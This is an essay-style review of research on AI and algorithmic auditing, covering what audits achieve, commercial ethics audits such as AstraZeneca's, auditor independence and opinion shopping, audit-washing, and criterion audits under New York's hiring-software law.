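In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences of audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalists, campaigners, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies. They counted many kinds of effect, including press coverage.

Research on AI audits has found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. Among studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, only 14 per cent had the word "accountability" in their abstracts, while about a third mentioned bias there. Journalists had the clearest successes. One investigation helped to end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won a court order that stopped welfare cuts made by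 an algorithm for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unknown because their reports are private.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study searched conference proceedings for academic audits, good and bad, but took its journalism from two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. A fair comparison would include the investigations that nobody acted on. The study gives no success rate for any group, so it can't show that a typical journalist's audit achieves more than a typical academic's. The best-documented changes often came through courts, regulators or public pressure, which an academic paper does not trigger by itself.

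Birhane and colleagues also concluded that audits achieve more when they name a specific target and make specific demands. This is plausible, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened after *Gender Shades*, because they cite "Actionable Auditing" in support, and Raji co-wrote that paper, this study and the 2022 survey.

### Inside commercial audits

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed auditors for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* to learn about audits that stay private. Between April and August 2022 they spoke to 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries, having approached 100. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and at the other five the interviewees audited their own employer.

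Most interviewees said companies sought audits because of regulation, above all the EU's planned AI Act, and many also mentioned fears about reputation. The audits followed the same planning, performing and reporting stages as a financial audit, but the auditors wrote their reports almost entirely for the client. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some were surprised to be asked.

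Clients were often unprepared for audits. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," one auditor said. Some couldn't locate the data behind a model or the people who had made decisions about it, so auditors spent much of their time helping clients set up basic records.

An interviewee in the 2022 survey said there were "literally no standards". Schiff and colleagues' interviewees mentioned dozens of regulations, standards and frameworks, which is some progress. But many still complained that they had no standard test even for bias.

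For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed an audit directly instead of relying on auditors' memories. They followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months. It had published ethical principles for AI in November 2020, and in late 2021 it hired a professional-services firm to check how far its staff had put them into practice. The researchers joined meetings and interviewed 18 people. They disclosed that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and they agreed not to name the audit firm.

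One of the first difficulties was deciding which systems counted as AI. A manager at AstraZeneca objected that his department had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis using long-established statistical methods. The company dealt with this by listing examples. Its rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test used during data analysis. The company still had no full inventory of its AI, so the auditors depended on departments to choose which projects they would examine closely, and a department could have offered its best-run project.

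The principles called for robust and inclusive data, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the models in the systems it bought. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee said he had tried to get access and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its rules only to what it builds itself, it may outsource its riskiest projects.

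The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, roughly the work of four people full-time. Nobody tested a model, and one participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less secret information than examining code and can improve systems that the company hasn't built yet. They accept that it can't establish what effects an AI system will have in use.

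AstraZeneca's approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and prompted departments to develop procedures. The researchers studied the difficulties of auditing and didn't measure its effects on the company's AI systems, so it is unknown whether the systems became safer or fairer.

More recent studies broadly agree with these findings, although they cover different audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on auditing AI as part of a larger system. Most of the audits it covers had no external, independent auditor, and it concludes that they resembled evaluations more than formal audits. But over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers design than of what auditors do. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data and disagreement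 over who is a legitimate auditor among the frequent obstacles to auditing. Neither study repeated the 2022 survey, so they don't show whether clients now follow more of their auditors' advice.

### Can an auditor be independent of a paying client?

Schiff and colleagues found that external auditors often combined auditing with consulting and hoped for continued work. Many said they might not be doing "true" auditing. Verma and colleagues call this double role a serious conflict of interest.

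Payment can distort the results even when every auditor is honest, because the client can search for a favourable auditor, a practice accountants call *opinion shopping*. Suppose an employer shows a faulty hiring tool to three auditors, each of whom would wrongly pass it 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the employer has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one pass, and it can keep the other reports to itself.

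Defenders reply that companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) treats a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as bans on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by the government. Since 2002, US law has barred accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

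But Congress passed that law after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, so the history of accountancy supports the safeguards more than it supports paid auditors who lack them. Lam and colleagues, who all work for the audit firm BABL AI, admit that little or nothing stops an AI auditor from making its audits easy to pass. In New York, an audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than local law requires may lose business to one that doesn't. Their admission is more credible because it doesn't help them sell audits.

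Auditors can still criticise a company that pays them. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights. The auditors, led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote in 2020 that some of its decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook replied that it would not make every change they called for. The weakness in this case was that Facebook could ignore the findings. The lead auditor also had a public reputation to protect, which matters less to a firm whose reports only its clients read.

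Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends learning from studies of audits in other fields, which offer clear precedents of auditors being compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them.

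Birhane and colleagues address the conflict of interest partly through their definitions. They classify anyone with a contract with the audited company as an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" required by the EU's Digital Services Act. This makes the conflict visible, but it puts an employee who answers to the product's managers in the same category as an outside firm with legal duties. A reader can therefore learn more from the safeguards on an auditor's independence than from the label.

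### Can an audit mean anything before there are standards?

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu warn that audit-washing can be worse than no audit, because it distracts from harm or even excuses it. They want rules that specify who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is done and how the auditor judges the results.

One example comes from privacy law. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who checks the company against goals the company set for itself. An assessment that Google submitted suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against Google's services during the same period.

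Another example is an assessment of Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar, which critics compared to ethics-washing. Goodman and Trehu use it to show the danger of companies auditing themselves without clear standards. But Birhane and colleagues report that a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, carried out the assessment for Facebook, which suggests that hiring an outsider isn't enough either.

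These cases show that audit-washing happens, but not how often, or whether agreed standards would have prevented it. Auditors can find faults without an agreed standard, as METR's work on frontier developers showed. Facebook's civil rights auditors had no predetermined framework, but their findings embarrassed the company. Standards matter more when an auditor declares that a system has passed, because readers then need to know which criteria it met.

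Lam and colleagues propose a *criterion audit*, in which the auditor turns a law or other set of requirements into conditions that evidence can show a system has met or failed. The company submits its evidence, and the auditor checks that it is true, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes the result for each condition, an overall outcome and an opinion.

Of the 14 main criteria written for New York's law on hiring software, eight concern the calculation of differences between groups, three concern who is responsible for the risk of bias, and three require an assessment of that risk. The company must also justify its choices. For example, if it counts an invitation to an interview as a success, it must explain why that is a better measure than a job offer.

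Published criteria let readers see what an auditor checked and object if it was too little. Readers still can't easily compare audit firms, because a competitor can publish looser criteria. BABL AI's criteria also cover management and risk assessment, which the law doesn't require, so a client looking for the cheapest legal audit could choose another firm. The method makes audits possible before the profession agrees on standards, but Lam and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on good laws and on outside bodies that certify standards and oversee auditors.

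Lam and colleagues worry that companies will shape auditing standards to suit themselves. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards-making, share prices and venture capital.

Written standards don't guarantee good audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a gap between auditing standards and practice for software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence.

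### Do technical tests crowd out other harms?

In the 2022 survey, just under four in five auditors checked the accuracy or fairness of a model, and the same share checked its training data. Only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. Nineteen of 46 auditors said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two provided documents showing they had. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that auditors focused on bias, privacy and explainability and seldom spoke to the public.

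These figures show what auditors neglect, but they don't prove that technical tests cause the neglect. In the same survey, 74 per cent said they examined real-world outcomes. AstraZeneca's audit had the opposite gap, covering procedures at length but testing no models. Schiff and colleagues found that clients' requests often followed regulation, so a law that requires one number will probably lead to audits built around that number.

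Some harms are hard to measure even when an auditor wants to measure them. An executive at the hiring-software company pymetrics told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients had no legal duty to check for bias against very small groups, and that small samples were a real problem. Interviews with people in these groups might reveal problems that an impact ratio can't.

One weakness of interviews is that companies can listen politely and change nothing. The head of internal audits at a social media company said he had seen many "feel-good moments" in workshops but none that led to a change in a model. He thought any good audit needed something measurable. A published error rate is harder for a company to dismiss than a general complaint, and other researchers can check it.

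*Access Denied* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute paper on simulated audits, treats comparisons between groups as only the first and least invasive step. A full audit would make these comparisons and also examine how people use a model's predictions to make decisions, which requires more access.

Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that shows candidates to recruiters over several pages. Candidates on the first page may be much more likely to get an interview, and an auditor who compared only the candidates' scores could miss this. In Lam and colleagues' method, the auditor who reviews the company's risk assessment would tell the colleague checking the statistics about the page order, and that colleague could then ask whether the company had measured its effect.
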